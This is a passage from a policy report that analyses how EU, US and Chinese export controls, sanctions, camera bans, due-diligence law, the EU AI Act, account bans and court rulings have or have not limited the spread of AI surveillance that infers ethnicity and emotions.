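The EU went further in 2021 with Article 5 of its Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821), a catch-all for "cyber-surveillance items" that are not on any list. Article 2(20) limits the term to dual-use products that are "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" and that work on data from computer or telecom systems, for example by collecting or analysing it.

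An exporter needs a licence if a national authority tells it that an item is or may be intended for internal repression, or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter itself is aware of such a purpose, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. The guidelines interpret "aware" as positive knowledge and say that a theoretical risk isn't enough, but they also expect companies to research their customers. Member states can choose a stricter rule that applies when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion.

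The definition leaves out most of what a safe city contains. According to the guidelines, cameras that film public places are not cyber-surveillance items, however high their resolution, because they don't take data from an information system. Software that recognises faces or emotions in stored video could qualify, as could a whole system that combines cameras with AI, but each must have been designed mainly for covert surveillance.

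Under the guidelines, surveillance in a public place can be covert even when the cameras are visible, if the operator processes the data for purposes that people don't know about. Ethnicity analytics fits this definition well, since a passer-by can see the camera but not the software sorting faces into Uyghur and non-Uyghur.

The harder condition to meet is "specially designed", because a vendor can argue that it built its classifier to search footage or count customers. Recital 8 of the regulation, which explains the purpose of Article 5, generally treats items for marketing or "user satisfaction" as harmless. Passenger satisfaction was one possible use listed for Amazon's emotion software in British stations. Noldus described the emotion software it sold to China's Ministry of Public Security as a research tool. Under today's rules, it could probably make the same sale without a licence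 unless the Dutch authority stepped in.

The guidelines mainly cover when exporters should alert the authorities, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. They don't legally bind exporters, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard points out. They list useful warning signs, such as advertising that promotes covert use or a buyer with close ties to a government that has a record of repression. But most interior ministries in autocracies would trigger the warning about government ties, and the guidelines leave exporters to judge when a warning sign amounts to knowledge.

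### The US Entity List

American policy on surveillance relies mostly on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign organisations. Exporters generally need a licence to send a listed organisation anything subject to US export rules, including ordinary computer parts, and BIS usually refuses. By July 2024 it had listed 103 organisations on human rights grounds, according to BIS (2024). The table shows the main additions of Chinese surveillance suppliers.

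| Date | Added to the Entity List |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu, iFlytek, Meiya Pico, Yixin and 20 police bodies in Xinjiang |
| June 2020 | CloudWalk, NetPosa, Intellifusion and others, with a police forensic institute |
| July 2021 | 14 companies and institutes, including the recognition company DeepGlint |
| December 2022 | Tiandy |
| March 2023 | Five Hikvision subsidiaries in Xinjiang |
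| December 2024 | Uniview |

IPVM found a function for labelling Uyghurs in the products or documents of five of these companies (Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii, Tiandy and Uniview). The Entity List is therefore the export control that comes closest to targeting trait inference, although it targets the companies and not the function. It also restricts only what the companies buy, so a foreign interior ministry can still order Hikvision cameras without breaking US export law.

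The United States also has a list of police equipment that needs a licence for most destinations. The entry in Base's *ECCN 3A981* includes polygraphs, fingerprint systems and "psychological stress analysis equipment". So the list already covers older tools for one kind of trait inference, guessing from a person's body whether they are lying. It's unclear whether software that estimates fear from a webcam picture would count as stress analysis equipment. Facial recognition isn't in the entry.

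### The 2024 proposal

In July 2024 BIS proposed adding facial recognition to its export controls. It gave ethnicity and religion as examples of what governments can infer from faces, and said that doing this by hand used to take thousands of hours. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except NATO allies, Switzerland, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand, according to the National Law Review.

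The proposed wording might still have missed ethnicity classifiers. It covered software for the "analysis and matching" of facial features, and a note excluded items that detect or authenticate people but don't identify them. A program that only labels a face as Uyghur doesn't match it to anyone. A camera system that both labelled and matched faces would have needed a licence as a facial recognition system, but an ethnicity classifier sold separately might not have.

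The proposal also included an end-user control, which would have required a licence to send any item on the US control list to police and security agencies in countries under a US arms embargo or classed as sponsors of terrorism. The control would have covered contractors that do police work, such as data centres and private prisons. It would not have covered goods off the control list or sales to police in other repressive countries.

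BIS had asked for views in 2020 and received 22 comments. Half of the commenters wanted controls on buyers and uses instead of a list of items, arguing that facial recognition is everywhere, for example in car locks and airports, and that a list would soon be out of date. BIS then proposed both kinds of control and expected fewer than 200 licence applications. That is few for a worldwide market, which suggests that BIS didn't expect the rule to affect much trade.

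The proposal never took effect. In August 2025 the government's regulatory agenda still listed a companion rule on military and intelligence agencies as a proposal, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A year later, six members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department to finish the rulemaking, in a letter released by Senator Wyden's office (2026). They wrote that American companies can still sell facial recognition to security agencies in countries of concern for domestic surveillance. They also asked BIS to control "biometric classification technologies" that sort people by race, sex or ethnicity. Such a control would close the gap in the 2024 wording, and the request is the clearest proposal so far for an export control on trait inference itself.

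### China's rules

China has all three kinds of control. Its Export Control Law took effect in December 2020, and more detailed dual-use regulations followed four years later. The Ministry of Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and a blacklist of foreign buyers, mainly defence companies. A catch-all rule covers unlisted items that could threaten China's national security or help spread weapons of mass destruction or terrorism.

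None of these rules makes repression abroad a reason to refuse a licence. China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch research network on China, concludes that Beijing has refined its export controls to pursue its strategic interests, for instance by limiting exports of some drone technology after Russia invaded Ukraine. Beijing also restricts the transfer of some AI know-how, including speech technology, to keep valuable methods at home. A company that licensed its algorithms to a foreign rival might therefore need permission, but one that shipped finished cameras generally wouldn't. The Chinese government has the means to stop exports of ethnicity analytics but hasn't chosen to.

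### One sale, three sellers

Suppose the interior ministry of a country under no arms embargo or sanctions wants to buy 1,000 street cameras, servers, face-matching software and a classifier that labels pedestrians by ethnic group. The ministry isn't on the US Entity List. It asks an EU company, an American company and a Chinese company for offers.

| | EU seller | US seller | Chinese seller |
|---|---|---|---|
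| Is the system on a control list? | No | No | No |
| Is the buyer on a blacklist? | The EU has no general list of abusive police forces | No | No |
| Does a catch-all apply? | Possibly, under Article 5 | Not on human rights grounds | Not on human rights grounds |
| Licence needed? | Only if the authority requires one | No | No |

The EU company has to decide whether its system is a cyber-surveillance item. The cameras alone are not, but the complete system could be, because the public doesn't know about the ethnicity labels. The company can argue, though, that it designed the classifier for something else. If the system qualifies and the ministry has written in the tender that it wants to track a minority, the company has to notify its national authority. If the tender specifies only "personal attributes", as Chinese police standards do, the company may not know the ministry's aim. The authority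 can still intervene if it hears about the sale another way, and EU law also lets member states control unlisted goods on human rights grounds.

The American company can ship without a licence if the servers don't contain restricted AI chips. If the buyer were a police bureau in Xinjiang, the Entity List would stop the sale. An existing rule on "military end users" also covers national police forces in China, Venezuela and a few other countries, but only for certain items. If the 2024 proposal had become law, the company would need a licence for the complete system, but it might not need one if the ministry already had cameras and wanted only the classifier.

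The Chinese company needs no Chinese licence. American law could still apply if its cameras contained enough restricted American parts, because US rules also cover such parts when another country re-exports them. The threshold is usually 25% of the product's value. An ordinary camera with one American chip would fall well below that.

So the ministry can get the system from any of the three sellers, and only the EU seller has to consider the harm. The gap widens if the ministry buys in stages. It could order plain cameras from one company and add ethnicity software later, as St Petersburg did, or download a vision model and train the classifier itself.

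### Denying components to Chinese companies

Hikvision's annual reports show that its revenue grew about 60% after BIS listed the company, from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to 92 billion in 2024. Net profit fell slightly over the same period, from 12.4 billion to 12.0 billion yuan, though a slowing Chinese economy, more spending on research and other countries' import bans could all have contributed. Hikvision might have grown faster without the listing, but the listing didn't cripple the company.

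Police in China have also kept buying from companies on the list. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), published by the Washington research group C4ADS, examined government purchasing in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. It covered about 346,000 records, nearly half of them from Inner Mongolia, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026).

C4ADS searched the records for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and flagged those that contained at least two. *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026) reports that this flagged 368 contracts in Xinjiang, about 0.3% of the region's records. Police bureaus were the buyers in 55 of them. Kondi nevertheless describes the police as the main buyers of surveillance equipment in the four regions. This could be true in Xinjiang too if many agencies signed the other 313 contracts.

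Kondi found that Hikvision and Uniview remain major manufacturers of the equipment, which mostly reaches the police through domestic distributors, especially the three big telecom companies. The evidence is stronger for Hikvision, because all the Xinjiang records date from after its listing in 2019, whereas Uniview was listed only four months before they end. But because the records begin in September 2020, they can't show whether Hikvision sold more in Xinjiang before the listing. Inner Mongolia's records go back to 2013, so that comparison would be possible there.

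The report's evidence doesn't establish its summary's claim that the procurement networks are "designed to stay a step ahead of sanctions and export controls". Police in any large country tend to buy through domestic distributors, and China's would probably do so even without sanctions. C4ADS acknowledges that the most sensitive contracts may never appear online and that comparisons between regions are only indicative.

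These data concern digital surveillance in general. Tatlow and Feng quote one security agencies' phrase that clearly describes trait inference, "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". The phrase shows that officials named the function in their paperwork, but not how many of them bought it.

Other companies on the list have also kept their police customers. Meiya Pico, which makes tools for extracting data from phones, has contracts with police in Tibet, according to The Record. Many suppliers aren't on the list. The Jamestown Foundation's *Xinjiang Security Expo Reflects the Limits of U.S. Sanctions* found that at least 16 of 50 companies at a security fair in Xinjiang had international connections, such as foreign customers or offices. The United States had not sanctioned any of the 16 over abuses in Xinjiang.

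The listings seem to have had some effect. After IPVM documented Tiandy's sales to Iran, Intel said it had stopped doing business with the company, and BIS listed Tiandy the same month. In December 2024 the Financial Times reported that the five Hikvision subsidiaries BIS had listed in 2023 had ended their surveillance contracts in Xinjiang. This is probably the best evidence that a listing changed a Chinese company's behaviour. But the listing may have changed who signs the contracts more than what equipment is on the streets, since Kondi still finds Hikvision's equipment in the four regions.

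### American chips in Chinese systems

American components still appear in Chinese surveillance systems, often legally. According to The China Project, the Hikvision equipment with Uyghur detection in the 2022 Hainan contract used Nvidia chips, three years after the US put Hikvision on the Entity List. The chips may have come from old stock or resellers. AP found that Nvidia had advertised in 2022 how two other Chinese surveillance companies used its chips, one of them to recognise people by the way they walk. Nvidia said those relationships had ended.

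Recorded Future's *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System* traces American technology to Chinese police through trade fairs, intermediary companies, local subsidiaries, acquisitions and the movement of skilled staff. Recorded Future found American hard drives in Xinjiang police systems. The drives don't perform trait inference, but a platform such as the IJOP needs storage for its records.

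*Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026) traced American and Taiwanese technology in projects in Xinjiang. Some of the purchasing documents were for vocational schools, which critics describe as places of indoctrination and detention. C4ADS (2026) found that the chips specified in the documents were too weak to need a licence under the AI chip rules.

This is a basic problem with using chip controls against surveillance. The United States designed them to slow China's development of the most powerful AI, so they cover the fastest chips. In October 2023 BIS set the main threshold at a score of 4,800. The score is roughly the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's Jetson TX2, a small module for cameras and robots, performs about 1.3 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values:

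1.3 × 16 ≈ 21

That is less than one two-hundredth of the threshold, yet a module like this can run a face classifier inside a camera. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover the chips in ordinary phones and laptops. An end-user control is the only practical way to restrict the use of such chips for surveillance, and it works only if the seller knows where they are going.

Even the fastest chips still reach China despite export controls. A July 2026 fact sheet from C4ADS, which wants stricter checks on distributors, reports that restricted chips arrive through resellers and third countries. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese companies also buy large numbers of advanced chips legally and use others through cloud services. In January 2026 the Trump administration began reviewing licence applications for some advanced chips case by case instead of presuming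 it would refuse them, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). In November BIS (2026) issued a rule against Chinese companies using restricted chips remotely in data centres abroad.

Blacklisted companies can also buy through their subsidiaries. In 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties, but on 10 November it began a planned one-year suspension of the rule as part of trade negotiations with China (Kharon, 2025). Without the rule, BIS has to find and list each subsidiary separately, as it did with Hikvision's in 2023.

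### Stopping sales to abusive governments

Sandvine, a Canadian maker of equipment that inspects internet traffic, is the best-known example of a supplier changing its behaviour because of an export control, though the case involved network monitoring rather than trait inference. In February 2024 BIS put Sandvine on the Entity List because Egypt's government had used its products for mass web monitoring and censorship. Sandvine depended on American technology, so it couldn't easily ignore the listing. In September 2024 it said it was leaving 56 countries it regarded as undemocratic. BIS removed it from the list the next month, citing its reforms.

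Pakistan fits this account less well. Its Sandvine system dated from 2018, and Amnesty International's evidence indicates that Geedge's system replaced it in 2023. BIS didn't list Sandvine until 2024, so the listing can't have caused the change. Earlier bad publicity may have contributed to the change, since Sandvine had already ended a contract in Belarus in 2020 after reports that the government had used its equipment to block websites during protests.

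| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Pakistan acquires Sandvine's system |
| 2020 | Sandvine ends its Belarus contract |
| 2023 | Geedge replaces Sandvine in Pakistan and reuses its hardware |
| February 2024 | BIS lists Sandvine over Egypt |
| September 2024 | Sandvine says it is leaving 56 countries |
| October 2024 | BIS removes Sandvine from the list |

When Sandvine, a Western supplier, left Pakistan, the government found a Chinese replacement, and the equipment Sandvine left behind made the switch easier. Export controls cannot recover hardware that a customer already owns. Amnesty International also found equipment from an American company, Niagara Networks, in the new system.

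Other sales have gone ahead because no rule covered them. Tatlow and Feng report that a Hong Kong subsidiary of Thales earned more than $10 million supplying the Hong Kong police with fingerprint and palm print systems in 2021 and 2023, after China imposed a sweeping national security law on the city. These systems identify people rather than infer their traits. An American company would have needed a licence, because fingerprint systems are on the US list, and the US has suspended licences for police equipment to China since the early 1990s. The European list doesn't include fingerprint systems.

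Chinese companies on the Entity List have kept seeking foreign customers. Dahua was marketing its skin-colour filter in Europe almost four years after BIS listed the company, and iFlytek signed its memorandum with Venezuela almost six years after its own listing. The listings don't restrict what a Chinese company sells, so they couldn't prevent either.

There is no well-documented case of Article 5 blocking a sale of face or emotion analysis. It may still have had effects that went unrecorded, since governments rarely publish refusals and a company that expects trouble may not bid.

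### Signalling disapproval

A government may also impose controls to show that it disapproves, whether or not they stop anything. The 2019 listings gave companies, investors and foreign buyers an official US judgement to cite. Hikvision's repeated assurances that it had dropped minority recognition suggest that it cared about its reputation, although the later contracts show that the assurances were unreliable.

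Blacklisting can also encourage companies to hide evidence. Hikvision deleted incriminating pages when IPVM asked about them, and a vendor that fears being blacklisted has a reason to keep its manuals offline. Researchers then lose the evidence that further listings depend on.

The signal sent by an export listing also weakens when the government makes exceptions. The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries in exchange for trade concessions and relaxed some chip controls during the same period. Foreign companies could reasonably conclude that the listings are open to negotiation. Students writing for the advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs (2026) complain that Washington condemns China's treatment of the Uyghurs but has failed to keep American technology out of Xinjiang's surveillance system.

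### The case for controls

The strongest argument for controls is that China isn't the only seller. In the data on surveillance AI deals, suppliers outside China accounted for 74% of the deals signed by the average autocracy or weak democracy. Many of them are in countries that already have export-control agencies. How much those agencies could achieve depends on how often a refused buyer finds another supplier:

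fall in deals = share covered by controls × share refused × (1 − share that switch)

Suppose governments outside China refused one in five of those deals, and half of the refused buyers then went to a Chinese company. The number of deals would fall by 0.74 × 0.2 × 0.5, or about 7%. If nine in ten switched, it would fall by about 1.5%. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but switching probably matters more than the number of refusals. Switching may be less common for specialised tools such as phone-unlocking software, which few companies make, than for cameras, which dozens sell.

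Controls can also stop companies in democracies from profiting from abuse, even when the buyer finds another supplier. A Dutch or American company that supplies emotion recognition to a police ministry has some responsibility for what the ministry does with it, whether or not a Chinese company would have supplied it instead.

Licensing also produces information. BIS said one purpose of its 2024 proposal was to gain "visibility" into who was buying American technology and why. Any licence record that listed the technology's function would be better evidence than most of what researchers have now.

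### The case against

China, the main supplier of AI surveillance to weaker regimes, is outside the controls and has no reason to join a system that treats its own police as abusers. Its industry is also large enough to replace most foreign parts. Kondi argues that controls aimed at named manufacturers therefore achieve less and less, and that governments should turn to distributors and end users. This would close some loopholes but would require far more investigators. BIS lost dozens of experienced staff in 2025, according to Kharon, and the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes bipartisan anger over a proposal to cut its budget further. BIS can still impose heavy penalties. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million hard drives without licences.

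Software is harder to control than hardware because a company can email an ethnicity classifier, while a hard drive has a serial number and must pass through customs. US and EU rules also generally exempt software that is already public, including open-weight models. A ministry that downloads one to rate posts for disloyalty needs no licence, and the job takes too little computing power for chip controls to prevent it.

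A control list entry broad enough to stop exports of software that sorts faces for police could also slow research into whether face recognition works equally well on every group, because researchers use similar software. Officials could prevent this by exempting the research software. The problem is one reason to prefer rules about buyers, at least where officials know who the buyers are.

Export controls don't apply to sales within a country. In the documented cases of trait inference where the supplier is known, it was usually domestic, so most of those cases would have gone ahead even if every country had enforced its export rules perfectly.

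## Other ways to limit the spread

Courts and data protection authorities have the best record of stopping surveillance systems, including one in Brazil that guessed the emotions of metro passengers. Unlike export controls, they can act on domestic systems as well as imported ones, but only where the government obeys them. Measures against sellers have mostly changed who supplies the equipment or who owns the company. Nearly all the evidence concerns AI surveillance in general rather than trait inference.

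### Bans on Chinese cameras

Any government can impose a procurement ban, which stops public bodies from buying certain equipment, or an import ban, which keeps it out of the country. In 2018 the US Congress barred federal agencies from buying telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE and security equipment from Hikvision, Dahua and the radio maker Hytera. In November 2022 Britain told its departments to stop installing cameras from companies subject to China's intelligence law at sensitive sites. Australia promised in 2023 to remove Hikvision and Dahua devices after an audit found more than 900 in government buildings, and Canada ordered Hikvision to close its Canadian business in 2025. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Hikvision and Dahua Facilitating Genocidal Crimes in East Turkistan* (2023) reports that EU institutions have removed the cameras from their buildings and that Denmark's Capital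 Region has stopped buying them.

The American ban is the most developed. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has to approve many electronic devices before they go on sale, stopped approving new models from the five companies in 2022. In June 2026 it extended the ban to some older models. The FCC's *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026) covers older models from Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera only when the buyer wants them for public safety, government buildings or other national security purposes, so it is narrower than the broad import ban described in AsiaOne's *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods* (2026). The FCC suspended the part about critical infrastructure because an appeals court had thrown out its definition of that term in 2024. A shopkeeper can therefore still buy an old Hikvision model,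 and owners can keep the cameras they have.

The rules still have some force. One American installer told the FCC that all of the installer's revenue came from Hikvision products. *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FCC blocked a video transmitter and a dashboard camera because they contained chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. The chips have built-in face detection, which finds a face in an image but does not identify or label the person. Hikvision has challenged the FCC's powers in court, but the judges did not seem persuaded, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*.

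Sellers can get around the bans by relabelling. In 2019 US prosecutors charged a New York company, Aventura Technologies, with selling Chinese equipment to the American military as American-made. More importantly, a ban protects only the country that imposes it. The Uyghur Human Rights Project says Hikvision supplies 155 countries, and a US ban doesn't stop a sale in Uganda. The bans also rest on fears of Chinese spying, so they cover particular manufacturers, whatever their cameras do. A police force could replace a Dahua camera that sorts people by skin colour with another company's camera that does the same.

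### Sanctions and investors

Financial sanctions limit a company's access to money. A government can freeze a company's assets and forbid all dealings with it, or only forbid its own citizens to buy the company's shares. In December 2021 the US Treasury forbade US citizens to buy shares in SenseTime, a Chinese facial recognition company that was about to list in Hong Kong. The Treasury said SenseTime's software could determine a person's ethnicity, with a focus on Uyghurs, so this is one of the few measures that a government has justified by trait inference. SenseTime rejected the accusation and postponed the listing, but it still raised about $740 million before the end of the month, with Chinese state-backed funds among the main buyers.

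In July 2023 the EU sanctioned NtechLab and Tevian, two of the Russian companies that had offered ethnicity analytics, over arrests of protesters in Moscow. Two years later St Petersburg was running ethnicity-analytics software, though it's unclear which company made it. Sanctions hurt most when a company needs foreign capital or customers, and neither SenseTime nor the Russian companies relied on them enough for sanctions to work. In 2022 the United States was considering full blocking sanctions on Hikvision, according to the Financial Times. Those would have been a stronger test of sanctions, because they could have frightened off the company's foreign customers. The United States didn't impose them, and American dealers still had Hikvision products in stock in 2026.

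Investors can also refuse to own shares in a surveillance company, even without a government order. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the world's largest investors, excluded the Israeli surveillance company Cognyte in December 2022 because of the risk that it was contributing to serious human rights violations. When a fund sells its shares, somebody else buys them, and the company keeps its products and customers. Exclusion can raise the company's cost of capital only if many investors do the same. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while the government reviewed the rules, partly out of fear that the fund might have to sell its shares in the big American technology companies.

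### Due-diligence law

Due-diligence laws require large companies to look for and try to prevent human rights abuses connected to their business. Regulators, and sometimes victims, can enforce these laws. France has had one since 2017. In 2022 Kenyan and French campaigners used it to sue the French company Idemia, which had supplied equipment for Kenya's biometric identity scheme. The parties settled in 2023, and Idemia agreed to strengthen its plan for preventing abuses. The case concerned identification rather than trait inference, and Kenya had already bought the equipment.

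The EU passed a similar law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, in 2024 and then cut it back. Under a revision agreed in December 2025, it will apply only to companies with more than 5,000 employees and net turnover above €1.5 billion, starting in July 2029. Noldus, which sold emotion recognition software to China's police ministry, is far smaller than that. The revision also dropped an EU-wide rule on when victims can sue.

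The directive would do little to restrain surveillance sales, even by companies above the threshold. It covers suppliers closely, but on the customer side it covers only distribution, transport and storage carried out for the company. It doesn't require a vendor to check how the police use a camera, and it excludes the distribution of export-controlled products once an authority has approved the export. It was written to address abuses in places like factories and mines, which happen before the product is sold.

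### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI regardless of who sells it. (Article 5 of the Dual-Use Regulation, a separate law, governs exports.) National authorities enforce the bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025, and can fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. The amendment added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but did not change the bans on trait inference.

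Three of the bans are most relevant to trait inference. Point (g) bans systems that categorise people individually from their biometric data to deduce or infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, political opinions or trade union membership. Point (f) bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Point (d) bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality.

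Each has a gap that police could use. Point (d) doesn't cover tools that support "the human assessment of the involvement of a person in a criminal activity" if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts. Point (f) doesn't cover policing or borders. Point (g) exempts both the "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" and the "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

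That last phrase matters most for ethnicity analytics, because a broad reading would let police sort anyone by race. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret it narrowly, as permission to organise a dataset. They give the example of police filtering images of child abuse by age, hair colour or scars to find victims. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning. Police who search stored station footage for people of one race could argue that the footage is a lawfully acquired dataset.

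The guidelines themselves also narrow the ban. They say that sorting people by skin colour is not prohibited, which might exempt Dahua's black, white and yellow filter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* raises the general problem that designers can avoid naming a sensitive trait and still get a similar result. The guidelines do treat estimating the ethnicity of passers-by as individual categorisation, even when the aim is to count people, so an EU city probably couldn't run St Petersburg's cameras as a "statistical tool".

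| Practice in the EU | Position under Article 5 |
|---|---|
| Inferring race, religion or politics from faces or voices | Banned, with the disputed police exception |
| Sorting people by skin colour | Not banned, according to the Commission |
| Spotting headscarves or crosses | Not banned, since clothing isn't biometric data |
| Inferring politics from posts | Outside point (g), but a separate ban on social scoring may apply |
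| Inferring emotions at work or school | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring emotions at borders or in police stations | Allowed, with safeguards to come |
| Scoring people for crime risk | Banned if it rests only on profiling or personality |
| Identifying faces live in public for the police | Banned, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent grave threats or find suspects in serious crimes |

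The AI Act's safeguards for emotion recognition have been delayed until 2 December 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European civil liberties groups, says public authorities have until August 2030. The Act also excludes systems used only for national security, but it covers those that police also use for ordinary crime.

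The best-known test of the AI Act so far concerned identification. In March 2025 Hungary let its police use facial recognition to find people at banned events. Budapest's Pride march was the obvious target, and legal scholars argued that this broke Article 5. The march went ahead in June with a huge crowd. Police then said they wouldn't pursue the participants, citing confusion over whether the event was legal, so their decision can't be credited to the AI Act.

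Article 5 doesn't cover exports unless people use the system's output in the EU. It bans use inside the EU, first supply for use there, and "placing on the market", which the Act defines as supply on the EU's own market. A German company that sold a race classifier to police in Munich could be breaking the law, but it could sell the same software to police in Cairo unless export rules stopped it. Lawmakers chose this limit knowingly. During the negotiations, Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* called it a "flagrant double-standard", and EDRi was still asking for an export ban in 2026.

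### Closing accounts

AI companies can directly see how customers use their models and can cut off those who use them for surveillance. OpenAI banned accounts involved with a protest-tracking tool in February 2025, and in October it banned another user who had asked ChatGPT to help design a "probe". The tool would have searched X, Facebook, Reddit and other sites for political, ethnic or religious content chosen by its operator, according to Engadget's *OpenAI has disrupted (more) Chinese accounts using ChatGPT*. The user said the work was for a government client. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, and it said the accounts it banned for such work appeared to belong to individuals rather than institutions, The Independent reported.

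The bans took away a writing and coding assistant, but none of the monitoring ran on OpenAI's models, according to Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project*. OpenAI (2025) described the tools in the February case as running on other companies' models. One appeared to use an open-weight model from Meta, which Meta can't switch off. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that the people the company bans increasingly use several models at once. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes another cluster, probably from China, that wanted help designing social media monitoring systems. The company banned it too, but the demand had evidently continued through 16 months of bans.

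Other companies have refused whole classes of customers. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by Chinese entities, wherever they are based. This rule excludes many harmless businesses along with police contractors, who can still use Chinese models that anyone can download. When Microsoft cut off some services to the Israeli military unit that had stored intercepted calls in its cloud, The Guardian reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

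Account bans are still worthwhile because they are easy to impose and produce evidence. Without OpenAI's bans, outsiders wouldn't know about the proposed model for tracking Uyghurs' travel.

### Courts and regulators

Residents and campaign groups can challenge a system in court or before a data protection authority, which enforces privacy law. They don't need to know who made the software.

The clearest case of stopping trait inference comes from São Paulo. In 2018 ViaQuatro, the private company that runs one of the city's metro lines, installed platform doors with cameras that used software from an American company, AdMobilize, to estimate passengers' sex, age and emotional reaction to advertisements. The consumer group Idec sued, and a judge ordered the cameras off within weeks. In 2021 a court ruled that ViaQuatro had violated passengers' rights by collecting the data without their consent,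 and an appeal court later raised the damages from 100,000 to 500,000 reais. The case was probably easier to win because the cameras were used for advertising and not by the police.

Authorities have also stopped police and city systems, though these identified people rather than inferring their traits. In 2019 the Italian city of Como installed Huawei's facial recognition near its railway station. Italy's data protection authority ruled in February 2020 that the city had no legal basis for using it, and Como had to turn the function off.

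A judge suspended Buenos Aires's facial recognition system in 2022. The city had said the system was for finding about 40,000 fugitives, but investigators found that the city had requested biometric data on some seven million people. A second judge ruled the system unconstitutional later that year because the city had introduced it without proper oversight, and an appeal court agreed in 2023. Under the ruling, the city could restart the system once it had working safeguards.

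Serbia's case is less conclusive. According to Feldstein, officials said Huawei's cameras would cover "every significant street and passageway" of Belgrade. The country's data protection commissioner rejected the police's assessment of the privacy risks in 2019, and the government withdrew draft laws that would have authorised facial recognition in 2021 and again in 2022 after protests. The cameras stayed up, and although the police say they don't use them to recognise faces, outsiders cannot check this.

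In December 2024, France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, reported that police officers had unlawfully used the face recognition function in their BriefCam software in one investigation. It ordered the interior ministry to remove or properly restrict the function, but the police could keep the rest of the software.

Court rulings don't work when governments don't feel bound by them. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police found him, probably with facial recognition, and a Russian court fined him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in July 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Russia, which had left the court's jurisdiction the previous September, ignored the judgment, and Moscow kept its facial recognition system.

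In June 2024, a judge of the Islamabad High Court ordered phone companies to stop giving the authorities access through Pakistan's interception system. The Supreme Court suspended the proceedings two months later.

These outcomes fit the finding that courts and the press matter more than a country's regime class. Brazil and Argentina were electoral democracies, not mature ones, on V-Dem's scale for 2021, but their courts acted. The list overrepresents places where lawyers can sue and reporters can follow the case, so it can't show how often such challenges succeed.

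### Contracts and loans

Legislators can act earlier than judges because they can refuse to fund a surveillance system before it is bought. But they often find out too late, as Nigeria's did with its broken ZTE cameras. In 2016 San Diego bought street lights with sensors to save energy, and residents later learned that police were using the cameras inside them. The mayor switched the cameras off in 2020, and the council then passed a law requiring its approval for surveillance technology. The law gave residents a public debate, but in 2023 the council approved 500 new street lights with cameras and number-plate readers.

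In countries that borrow from China for "safe city" projects, it would help legislators to see the loan terms. A borrowing government can publish its contracts, and international lenders can ask it to. Kenya's new government published parts of its railway loans from China's Export-Import Bank in November 2022, after campaigners had gone to court for them. The documents included a confidentiality clause and required disputes to be arbitrated in Beijing, but publishing them didn't change the terms. Police contracts are also easier to keep secret than railway contracts, because officials can claim that disclosure would help criminals.

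### Agreements between states

The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative in 2021. In March 2023 the United States and 24 other governments endorsed the initiative's code of conduct. They promised to consider human rights when they license exports of dual-use technology, to share information about risks and to encourage companies to check their customers. The code is voluntary and adds no technology to any control list. Neither China nor Israel has endorsed it. No government has publicly said that it refused a surveillance sale because of the code, though refusals are usually secret.

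Governments and companies send delegates to standards bodies, and those delegates could delete the race field from a draft like the ITU's. Opposition can work at the ITU, where Huawei's "New IP" proposal to redesign the internet's basic protocols stalled in 2020 after European and American objections. But nobody has documented a case in which delegates removed a field for ethnicity, and foreign delegates have no say in Chinese police standards.

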